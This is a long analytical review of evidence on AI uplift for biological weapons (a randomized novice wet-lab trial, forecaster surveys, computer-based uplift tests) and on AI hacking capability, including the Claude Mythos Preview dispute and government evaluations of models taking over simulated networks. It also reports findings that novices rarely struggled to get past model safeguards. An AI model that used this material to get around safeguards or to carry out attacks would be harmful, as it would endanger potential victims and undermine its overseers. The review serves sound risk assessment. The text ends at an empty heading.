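*Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* applies this argument to whole weapons programs. It argues that threat assessments overrate knowledge that people can write down and underrate tacit skill, the difficulty of fitting the stages of a project together, and the need for a lasting organization of people and equipment. If so, a program could still fail even if AI improved every step.

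Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), scientists at SecureBio, object in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the term "tacit knowledge" covers skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with a supervisor and in weeks without one. Learning to run a whole procedure in order and on time takes weeks to months, and learning to diagnose undocumented failures takes years. They argue that the simplest route to causing harm needs only the basic skills, which are common. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedicine in 2022, but those students had teachers, so the figure doesn't show that people can learn the same skills alone.

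Brent and McKelvey cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. His case shows that a determined amateur can sometimes acquire practical skill, but it doesn't show how many others tried and failed. Making explosives also requires different skills from growing viruses.

Much of this dispute is about how often a beginner working alone succeeds, and how much AI changes that. An experiment can measure both.

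### The Active Site trial

In the summer of 2025 the research nonprofit Active Site ran the largest experiment of this kind so far, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Active Site recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with the filters that block dangerous biology questions switched off. Everyone took a four-hour class on using AI before learning which group they were in.

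Participants then had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. The organizers gave them goals but no instructions, and left them to work out which materials to use. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus, which stood in for the main steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The scientists who judged the samples didn't know which group had made them.

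Five of the 76 people without AI completed all three core tasks (6.6%), compared with four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%). The difference was not statistically significant. With two more successes, the AI group would have had the higher completion rate.

The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true values that fit the data, runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the novices' chances of success by about three-quarters, multiplied them by about two and a half, or had any effect in between. In percentage points, the nine successes are consistent with anything from a loss of about ten points to a gain of about seven.

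The trial rules out that the AI of mid-2025 enabled a large share of novices to finish this work in eight weeks. The true success rate with AI was probably no higher than about one in eight. AI could still have doubled a small chance of success. Hong and colleagues calculate that a trial with so few successes would have had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. They had planned the trial assuming much higher success rates, 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it.

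The setting was easier than a real attempt in some ways and harder in others. Participants didn't have to buy equipment, obtain materials or join the tasks into one project, and the virus was simpler to make than influenza. But they had limited hours, could not study at home and could not ask anyone for help.

### Where the AI group did better

Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for each task, including a warm-up exercise and an extra measurement task:

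| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 78% | 82% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA (extra) | 7% | 10% |

The gap in growing cells just missed statistical significance. It was significant among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, where 80% succeeded with AI and 63% without. The AI group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner. However, Hong and colleagues tested four tasks without the kind of correction that OpenAI used in its 2024 study, which made it more likely that one of them would look significant by chance.

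The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 smaller steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because the same people appear at every step and an early lead carries forward. After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The best guess is a modest benefit, but the data are also consistent with no benefit.

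These results are some evidence against a simple version of the tacit knowledge argument. The researchers had expected growing cells to be hard because it requires skills that people usually learn from a mentor, such as sterile technique and judging the cells' health by eye. More than half of the novices without AI succeeded, and AI seemed to help more with this task than with any other. However, both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model. Watching someone do the work seems to teach some of what text can't, and people could do that before chatbots existed.

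Experience with AI also lowered expectations of it. Between the second and eighth weeks, people who had AI came to think it helped them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

### Bad advice and unskilled hands

The AI group did worst, relative to the other group, at assembling DNA. AI should have been most useful in the part of that task done on a computer, where participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA and a suitable method. In November 2026 researchers from SecureBio and RAND reported what had gone wrong, after reading the participants' AI conversations and laboratory notebooks.

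Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found that many people in the AI group had requested both right and wrong pieces and then used the wrong ones. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the group as having requested the right materials. Only 12 of them finished the task, which made a lack of practical skill seem to be the problem. But only 29 people made their last attempt with both the right pieces and a workable method, so the success rate at the practical stage may have been as high as 41% (12 out of 29) rather than 21% (12 out of 56).

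AI models had often given incorrect advice at this stage. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and answer badly worded questions better. If all 60 people who requested materials had chosen correctly and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 of the 77 (32%) would have finished the task, twice the actual rate. This estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory. Correct advice on this task also would not have enabled anyone to complete the other two.

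The reanalysis weakens the skeptics' case, because improving the model can fix wrong advice but not a user's clumsiness. The practical barrier remains, though, since more than half of the people who chose correctly still failed.

### What the forecasters expected

Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the share of each group in the trial that would complete all three core tasks. The table gives their median forecasts and the assumption the trial's designers used to decide how many people to recruit.

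| | Internet only | Internet and AI | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | +8 points | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | +10 points | 1.3 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | +15 points | 2.3 |
| Designers' assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% | +21.6 points | 2.1 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 points | 0.8 |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists. The differences and ratios are between group medians, so they may not match what any one forecaster expected.

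Superforecasters came closest to the novices' actual success rates. Their forecasts were about one percentage point too high for the group without AI and 11 points too high for the group with it, while the virologists' forecasts were 23 and 35 points too high. The two groups of forecasters were almost equally wrong about the difference between the success rates with and without AI. The virologists were closer on the ratio of the two rates, because they expected AI to raise success by only a third, while the superforecasters expected AI to double it. The difference is more useful for estimating how many more people AI would make capable, and the ratio is more useful for applying the result to harder work, at which far fewer novices would succeed.

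How well the trial supports the conclusion that everyone overestimated AI depends on the measure. Every group forecast a larger gain in the success rate than the seven points that the data allow, though the superforecasters' forecast was only just too high. But the forecast ratios of success with AI to success without it are all within the range that the data allow. The trial therefore shows that forecasters expected too many AI-assisted successes, but not that they were wrong about how much AI multiplies a novice's chances.

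The virologists' optimism about novices is surprising. If laboratory work depends on skills that outsiders underestimate, virologists should have been the most doubtful that novices could do it. They may have forgotten how hard the work was when they started.

The ranking of the groups is uncertain. The Forecasting Research Institute found no statistically significant difference between the groups in any of its tests. The closest to significance was the gap between the virologists and everyone else on the AI group's success rate (p = 0.065). When the institute repeatedly drew random samples from its respondents, the order of the groups stayed the same in more than 75% of them. This moderately supports the order, but the forecasts were about a single trial. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters lost to experts on AI because they expected too little change, whereas a similar caution helped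 them here.

### Revised risks and repeat trials

The institute also asked forecasters to estimate the chance that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did at least $1 trillion in damage. Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, knowing the trial's results. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, 30 kept them and nine raised them. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

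The change is small compared with the disagreement among forecasters. The middle half of the original estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. Among the 15 people who had best predicted the trial's results (ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts), the estimate fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

Forecasters gave a median estimate of 0.7% for the outbreak if a repeat of the trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it. A fivefold gain in laboratory success would thus roughly double their estimate of the risk, presumably because an attacker also needs materials, time and the wish to kill people.

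They didn't expect such a result soon. Their median forecast for the AI group was 7% if someone repeated the trial with 2026 models, and 11% in 2030. They made these forecasts before Rodriguez and colleagues showed how many failures began with bad advice that newer models avoid, so 7% may be too low. Forecasters have also repeatedly underestimated AI's scores on written tests, though the trial showed that high scores don't guarantee success in the laboratory.

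Active Site has said it intends to repeat the trial, but no results with 2026 models seem to have come out by early December 2026. Luca Righetti, who helped run the first trial, wrote for METR (2026) that it cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year of work. Four new frontier models came out while it was running. He proposes a trial about every six months and thinks a shortage of skilled staff is a bigger obstacle than money.

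A repeat trial of the same size would easily detect a jump to 25% but would probably miss a smaller change. To have a 90% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial would need about 350 people in each group, more than four times as many as Active Site had.

### Trials on paper and on computers

AI has helped people much more in trials where they only had to produce an answer or a plan. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) had novices take eight sets of computer-based biology tests, with or without AI. The tests covered "dual-use" work, which can serve both peaceful and harmful ends. Accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to just over 17% with it, or roughly 3.4 times. The paper's own figure, that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate, compares odds, meaning the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of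 a wrong one.

On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5% without AI and 28% with it, while experts scored 22%. Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and the novices had ample time.

The AI models often did better alone than when novices used them. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49% alone, while novices with AI scored 25%. Novices failed to use some of the models' knowledge even on tests, and in a laboratory, clumsiness or poor judgment could further limit what they did with it.

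In a long virology exercise, novices without AI scored slightly higher than those with it (58% against 53%). Zhang and colleagues suspect AI didn't help because they had given everyone the key scientific paper, which left less for AI to find. They had also accidentally left out part of the participants' instructions, so the result is hard to interpret.

The study's sample was small for such a strong claim. Ten people without scientific backgrounds did most of the written tests, alternating between working with AI and without it, and 47 others did the programming tasks. *Novice Uplift?*, a critical essay, objects that 17% is still poor performance and that nobody in the study did any laboratory work. Both objections are fair, but they don't undermine the finding that AI helped these people more than a search engine did.

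Developers' own trials have mostly asked people to write plans, including the trial that led Anthropic to add safeguards to Claude Opus 4. Zhang and colleagues note that some earlier trials of this kind had only eight to ten participants. Anthropic later tested people with doctorates in biology. Those who used Claude Opus 4.5 scored about twice as high on a virus reconstruction plan as a group without AI. In a 2026 trial of Claude Mythos Preview, the average scores were 0.64 with AI and 0.37 without, but none of the plans was fully workable.

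These trials suggest that AI helps more with planning than with carrying out the plan, and that it helps people with training too. No large trial has tested trained biologists in a laboratory. They would be better than novices at spotting bad advice, but they also need less help, so we can't infer from Active Site's result how much AI would help them.

Active Site was largely independent of the developers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by AI developers, helped pay for the trial and had a representative on its advisory board, but had no authority over the design.

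More recent work has begun to test AI on routine laboratory problems. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, tests AI systems on 100 tasks that involve interpreting raw experimental data. It doesn't measure how well novices do when they use the AI. Automation could also make some manual skills unnecessary. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, describes a laboratory in Shanghai where AI turns a plain-language request into an experiment and runs the instruments. People still built the laboratory, prepared its chemicals and dealt with some of the breakdowns. Nobody has measured how much such a system would help a novice.

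### The record of misuse

No mass biological attack carried out with AI's help was publicly known by July 2026. Smaller attacks and failed plots are harder to rule out, because investigators may not discover or disclose that a suspect used a chatbot. According to *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026), an article in MIT Technology Review's Japanese edition, Anthropic has acknowledged that users asked its model how to make dangerous pathogens. Such requests don't show that the users intended to follow any instructions or could have done so.

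The lack of a known mass attack is weak evidence that AI is harmless, because biological attacks of any size are rare. Mouton and colleagues cited 36 in 50 years, or about 0.7 a year. If AI-assisted attacks doubled that rate, there would still be about a 49% chance of none in any one year and a 24% chance of none in two. Mass attacks are much rarer, so we would learn little from even a long period without one.

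Active Site's participants used models without the safeguards that companies added in 2025. If those models still gave novices little help, the safeguards can't explain much of the absence of attacks by novices that year. Safeguards may matter more for the models of 2026, whose effect on novices in a laboratory nobody has reported.

It is also unclear how well the models' safeguards work. Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of their participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty in getting past the safeguards, and conclude that they barely reduce misuse. But a participant could mention no difficulty without having defeated a safeguard. And since the Virology Capabilities Test leaves out explicitly hazardous material, its questions were less likely to trigger refusals than a real attacker's would be.

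## The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview

An AI model that can read and write code could carry out a whole cyberattack itself, without the manual laboratory skills that novices lacked in Active Site's trial. Warnings about hacking are also easier to check than warnings about biological weapons, because researchers can build a simulated company network and see whether a model breaks into it. In April 2026 Anthropic issued a warning about hacking, and critics immediately called it hype.

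### What Anthropic announced

On April 7 Anthropic announced a model, Claude Mythos Preview, and said it did not plan to offer it to the general public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), AI could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software flaws. Within a few weeks Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years and let an attacker remotely crash any machine running it. Another was in a line of video-processing code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it.

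An attacker who finds a flaw in software still needs an exploit, which is a way of using the flaw to do something the software should not allow. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that Anthropic was most worried by Mythos Preview's ability to both build exploits and combine them into a complete attack. In one case it combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to turn an ordinary user's access into full control of the machine.

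Project Glasswing gave the model to organizations that could fix such flaws before attackers had similar tools. The 11 launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organizations received access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free use of the model. The company expected that it would "not be long" before similar abilities spread, and said the consequences "could be severe", but gave no date or probability. It hoped to release models of this class once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs.

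Most of the announcement therefore described an existing model, and only the part about the spread of these abilities and its consequences was a forecast. Outsiders could not easily check the claims about the model, because Anthropic described only flaws that developers had already fixed. For many of the others it published a hash, a short code computed from a hidden document. When Anthropic reveals the document, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that the text has not changed since April. A matching code proves that Anthropic did not invent the flaws later, but not that they are serious or that a cheaper model would have missed them.

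Four claims in the announcement can be tested separately: that Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at finding flaws, that it was much better at exploiting them, that it could carry out a complete attack unaided, and that it was well ahead of its rivals.

### The skeptics' objections

A day after the announcement, Gary Marcus, the cognitive scientist who had doubted predictions of rapid AI progress, replied in *Three reasons to think*. He objected that Anthropic had tested an attack on a browser with its sandboxing turned off, which removed the barrier that keeps a web page's code away from the rest of the computer. He also argued that models anyone can download could already do a fair amount of what Mythos Preview did, and that it was only incrementally better than other recent models. He accepted Mythos Preview as a proof of concept and a reason to improve regulation, but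 not as an immediate threat.

The following week, in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, the writer Cal Newport cited research from 2024 in which GPT-4 exploited 87% of the known flaws it was given. Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, had already found more than 500 unknown ones. On a well-known security benchmark, Opus 4.6 had scored 66.6% and Mythos Preview 83.1%, which Newport considered solid but incremental progress. He advised readers to discount AI companies' claims almost entirely until someone independent had verified them. The security researcher Bruce Schneier took a similar view in an interview, *Claude Mythos Is Mostly “Marketing Hype”*.

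Security professionals raised different objections in Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (May 20, 2026). Isaac Evans, who runs the security company Semgrep, called the model "a real technical advance" but thought the public response went beyond what anyone knew about its practical effects. A researcher with early access said AI had been finding more flaws than people could handle "for months if not years", and that the hard part was checking and fixing them. Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI official, said criminals had become very good without AI, and that ransomware attacks already took less than an hour.

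Evans and Kaiser were talking about harm, so they could be right even if every technical claim in the announcement was true. Marcus and Newport disputed the capability itself. None of the skeptics gave a probability, so neither side can receive a Brier score.

### Finding flaws

The argument that cheaper models could find the same flaws relied heavily on one experiment. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort describes how his company, AISLE, gave eight small, cheap models the piece of code containing Mythos Preview's best-known discovery, a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. All eight spotted it. On the subtler OpenBSD flaw, only one of eight recovered the full explanation.

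*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay that weighs the skeptics' arguments, lists Schneier, Marcus and Newport among those who quoted this experiment. Newport seems to have counted it twice, once as a finding by the head of Hugging Face and once as Fort's. Several well-known people agreed with each other, but they drew on much the same evidence.

AISLE had also done the hardest part of the search by picking out the relevant code for the models, and it sometimes gave them hints. A real search may start with hundreds of thousands of files. Fort acknowledges this but argues that a good search system would narrow down the code in the same way, and that the system matters more than the model.

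After a critic raised the issue, Fort tested whether six of the models could recognize the corrected FreeBSD code as safe. They wrongly reported a flaw in 12 of 18 runs. At that rate, a scan of 1,000 safe functions would produce about 667 false alarms. The rate on ordinary code would probably be lower, because corrected code still closely resembles the flawed version, and one of the six models made no mistakes. Still, a model that flags almost all code as dangerous can pass a test that includes only dangerous code.

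AISLE has stronger evidence from its full system, which uses various companies' models and had found more than 180 confirmed flaws in over 30 projects since mid-2025. Fort adds in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* that the system found three more in FreeBSD after Anthropic had finished its own scan. Mythos Preview had therefore missed flaws that another system could find. However, AISLE sells that system, and the three discoveries don't show that it would have found everything Mythos Preview did.

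By the beginning of June, about 50 of Anthropic's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and Anthropic was adding about 150 organizations. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the most thorough review of the public evidence, found that the number of serious flaws disclosed by 21 notable organizations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rated Mythos Preview as highly as elite security researchers, although it found no entirely new types of flaw.

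Epoch AI points out that these organizations were also spending much more on the search. Older models might have found many of the same flaws with a similar budget. Results from curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, support this explanation. Its developers had reportedly used several AI tools before Mythos Preview, which found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead developer saw no evidence that it searched better than the earlier tools.

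Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview was very good at finding flaws but that earlier models were too. Its main advantage may have been that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws were serious. That would still save a lot of work if, as the researcher in Insurance Journal's article said, checking is the hard part. A direct test would give Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 the same code, budget and search system, then compare how many confirmed flaws each found.

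Developers did fix many flaws. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the Linux kernel project patched more than 1,000 in October alone, and that major technology companies were fixing hundreds in a single update. These totals include flaws that people and other AI models found, and they don't show how many known flaws were still unfixed.

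### Exploiting them

The evidence that Mythos Preview was better at building exploits is much stronger. Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of which measure this skill, into one index. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. In Anthropic's own tests, Mythos Preview could often build an exploit that let an attacker run any code they liked, which earlier models could rarely do.

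Fort's experiment fits this too. The cheap models could explain whether a flaw was exploitable, but none came up with the central idea in Mythos Preview's attack on FreeBSD. Some proposed alternatives, which AISLE did not test. Fort wrote that inventing such an idea is where a model of this class "genuinely separates" itself from the others.

Marcus was right about the browser test, because a successful attack on Firefox with the sandbox off does not show that a model could take over a normal user's computer. Newport also quotes a security researcher who noted that the attack built on flaws Opus had already discovered. But Anthropic's technical report, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), also described another attack that combined four browser flaws and escaped the sandbox, as Fort's article mentions. Mythos Preview also made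 a large gain on ExploitBench, a test that leaves standard protections on, although a model can get full marks without leaving the sandbox.

### Attacking a network unaided

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) provided the independent testing that Newport had asked for. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes AISI's first results, from April. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. It was also the first model to complete "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a person about 20 hours. It finished the attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

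AISI then tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, along with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In December it reported on Zero Energy, a harder simulation that had stronger security and whose designers had not planted a way in. The results come from AISI's first evaluation and from its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* and *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

| Simulated network | Model | Complete takeovers |
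|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, early version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower (industrial systems) | Mythos Preview, early version | None |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | Every completed run |

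Ten attempts are too few to rank similar models. If two models were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as six against three more than a third of the time. The December result is much clearer. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. A model with a true success rate of 78% would do that only about one time in 20. Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing.

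These simulations also help explain how a model could look incremental on one test and alarming on another. Suppose that all 32 steps of The Last Ones are equally hard and that one failure ends the attack. A model that finishes 30% of the time must succeed at each step with probability 0.3^(1/32), or about 96.3%. To finish 60% of the time, it needs 0.6^(1/32), or about 98.4%. A gain of about two percentage points per step, which would hardly show on a benchmark of single tasks, doubles the number of completed attacks. Real steps differ in difficulty and models can retry, but small improvements in reliability still add up over a long attack.

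All of these tests were easier than a real attack in important ways. In the April and May tests, AISI gave the models access to the networks at the start, nobody was defending the networks, and the models were not penalized for setting off alarms. In April AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack "small, weakly defended" systems once someone had gained access. Zero Energy was harder, but it also had no security team watching, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. AISI had also switched off the model's safeguards, so members of the public could not simply repeat the attack.

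The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra against a range of other targets. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the model consistently found and exploited serious flaws but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. It was also hardly better than GPT-5.6 Sol at avoiding detection (52% against 51%). Avoiding detection matters because real networks, unlike AISI's simulations, often have people and software looking for intruders.

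### How far ahead of other models

Anthropic's lead appeared to be brief. On April 30, Willison (2026) summarized AISI's findings as showing that GPT-5.5 was comparable to Mythos Preview but, unlike Mythos Preview, already available to anyone. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported AISI's view that recent gains were not limited to one family of models.

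Epoch AI found that many of these comparisons had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5 in capability, while Anthropic's partners received a stronger version. Several of the benchmarks were also too nearly solved to distinguish the best models. With harder benchmarks included, Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the trend, with an interval of one to five months, and that the stronger version of Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead. The intervals for the two models overlap, so it is less certain that one was ahead of the other than that both were above the trend.

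Anthropic later raised Opus 4.6's score on the benchmark Newport used from 66.6% to 74%, which reduces Mythos Preview's lead from about 16 points to nine. This seems to strengthen his case, but Epoch AI thinks models have little room left to improve on the test, partly because unclear task descriptions keep even a perfect model from scoring 100%. Mythos Preview completed 29.2% of the long simulated attacks designed by Irregular, where models still had plenty of room to improve, while Anthropic's later Opus 4.8 completed 16.6%.

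Marcus's claim that Mythos Preview was only incrementally better doesn't fit Epoch AI's estimate that it was seven months ahead of the trend, since even the low end of the interval is three months ahead. But at an ordinary pace of progress, a similar model would still have arrived by about November 2026. Those seven months matter much more to a company that can patch its software in weeks than to a hospital that replaces its computers every ten years.

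It is harder to say when models that anyone can download will catch up. In AISI's 2025 tests, they trailed the best models in hacking by six to ten months, and AISI later found that the gap had narrowed. If the older lag still applied, a downloadable equivalent of Mythos Preview would appear between October 2026 and February 2027. But AISI warns that its results don't predict whether such models will match the recent jump.

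### What forecasters had expected

Independent forecasts of AI hacking ability were mostly too low. The AI Digest survey's median forecast for the end of 2025 was 20 points too low on Cybench, a hacking benchmark. By April 2026, Mythos Preview had essentially solved the benchmark.

People who relied on trends did no better. AISI tracks an 80% time horizon for hacking tasks, like the one METR uses for software. In November 2025 it estimated that this horizon was doubling every eight months, which is 2.8-fold growth a year. In February 2026 it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, or 5.9-fold growth a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then far exceeded both trends.

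AISI put the time horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, at 16 minutes. Reaching eight hours would require a 30-fold increase, or log₂ 30 ≈ 4.9 doublings, which would take about 23 months at the faster rate. Within about eight months, Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's tasks that were eight hours or longer, on every attempt. Six tasks are too few to establish the model's exact limit. AISI had said that its curve was not a prediction, but a forecast based on it would have put this result far too late.

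The dispute is mainly about finding unknown flaws in real software, which neither the Cybench question nor AISI's trend covered. They show that forecasters underestimated AI's hacking skill in general, but not what those forecasters would have said about Anthropic's particular claims.

### The release decision and the US government

Two months after the announcement, Marcus added to the skeptics' case in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, noting that the world had not ended and that Anthropic had "tacked some guardrails on" and put the model on sale. He compared this to OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 and called the pattern "scare, hype, release".

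Anthropic had a commercial interest in sounding alarming, and Marcus pointed out that its valuation had risen. The later release is weaker evidence of bad faith than he suggests, because Anthropic had said in April that it wanted to offer such models once it had better safeguards. In October it still offered versions with fewer restrictions only to approved security professionals. OpenAI similarly kept GPT-6 Astra's most advanced hacking abilities from the public in September.

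It is less clear whether holding back Mythos Preview prevented any harm. GPT-5.5 provides a partial check, since it was nearly as capable on many tests and publicly available within weeks, and no cyber catastrophe followed. But GPT-5.5 was worse at building exploits and had its own safeguards, and the fixes that Glasswing's partners made could also have reduced what attackers were able to do with it. The lack of a catastrophe that spring is therefore evidence against the most alarming press coverage, such as a *New York Times* column's scenario of every criminal hacking major infrastructure, but it is only weak evidence of what an unrestricted release of Mythos Preview would have done.

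In June, the US government issued a directive on Anthropic's models. In a survey just before this, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel had given a 50% chance that a major government would restrict the release of an AI model by 2030. The commentary *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026) describes the directive as "pulling the plug" on the company's Fable and Mythos models, and says that the model returned in July with the government involved.

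If the panel's question counts a restriction this brief, it has already resolved yes, and the panel's forecast of a 50% chance by 2030 gets a Brier score of 0.25. The timing is more revealing than the score, since the panel probably did not expect a restriction so soon. Its 50% chance, spread evenly over the period, comes to only one or two percent in any given month. The directive also shows that officials took the danger seriously, but not that they were right to, because they may have relied partly on Anthropic's own account.

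### Which claims and objections held

| Claim or objection | Made by | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Much better at exploiting flaws | Anthropic | Held |
| Much better at finding flaws | Anthropic | Undecided: spending rose at the same time |
| Can carry out a complete attack unaided | Anthropic | Held on undefended networks |
| Similar abilities will soon spread | Anthropic | Held for rival developers; undecided for downloadable models |
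| The browser test had no sandbox | Marcus | Held, but for one demonstration |
| Cheaper models can find the same flaws | Marcus, Newport, Schneier | Held when someone had already picked out the code |
| Only incrementally better | Marcus, Newport | Did not hold for exploits; may hold for finding flaws |
| Not an immediate threat | Marcus, Evans | Held through the spring |

The last objection guided policy only briefly. In early November, British officials had not yet seen a rise in exploitation to match the rise in discovered flaws. Three weeks later the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cyber defense agency, reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, often with cheap downloadable models. This is closer to what the security professionals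 described in May than to the large numbers of previously unknown flaws that Anthropic feared. In December the agency titled its next warning *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (NCSC, 2026).

The most important open question is how well such models perform against a monitored network. AISI said in May that it was developing simulations with active defenses. If the best models still succeed in those simulations, laboratory demonstrations will be much closer to real threats than the skeptics assumed in April. If alarms and human defenders stop most attacks, Evans's distinction between a technical advance and its practical effect will have held for much stronger models than the one he was discussing.

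## Cyberattacks carried out with AI

A model's ability to take over a simulated network does no harm until the model attacks a real one. Forecasts of AI-enabled attacks are forecasts of harm, and they are harder to check than forecasts of test scores. Police and companies can count break-ins and losses, but they usually don't know whether the attacker used AI. Investigators who find signs of AI see only some of the cases, and probably miss the attackers who are best at hiding their use of it.

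### What each group expected

Developers have publicly treated hacking as a serious danger since at least 2023, when OpenAI made cybersecurity one of the four risk areas in its Preparedness Framework. Few of their warnings included a deadline. Anthropic came closest in April 2026, when it said it expected abilities like those of Claude Mythos Preview to spread soon, with possibly severe consequences, but it gave no date or probability.

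Many professional network defenders expected less harm from AI in the near future. In May, Insurance Journal reported that some of them doubted such a model would immediately let criminals carry out attacks they couldn't before. Cynthia Kaiser, the former FBI official, said most threats still didn't rely on AI. Nick Adam of the financial company State Street thought the computing power and extra software the model required were keeping many people from using it, but he expected that barrier to fall "pretty quickly". Nine days before the article appeared, Google had announced the first known case of a major criminal group using AI to find an unknown software flaw, which the group planned to exploit on a large scale.

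None of these professionals gave a probability. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) effectively did, because its analysts use a published government scale in which each term stands for a range of probabilities. They are cybersecurity experts who can draw on classified intelligence. But the agency, like AI developers, has a reason to sound worried, since governments spend more on cyber defense when they fear attacks.

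NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, published in January 2024, covered the next two years. NCSC expected AI to help attackers most with phishing and other ways of deceiving people, because a chatbot avoids the spelling and translation mistakes that often give scammers away. Novices would gain the most from this, though from a low base. NCSC expected attackers to keep relying on human expertise to write malware, find flaws and move through a network after the first break-in. The forecast also assumed no breakthrough toward AI that surpasses people at most mental tasks.

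In May 2025 the NCSC published *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, which extended its earlier forecast. It now expected the most important advances to come from AI-assisted work on software flaws. Attackers already needed only days to exploit a flaw after its disclosure, and the agency expected AI to shorten that time further, putting organizations that were slow to install fixes in the most danger. It also said that "technical surprise is likely".

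### Scoring the British forecasts

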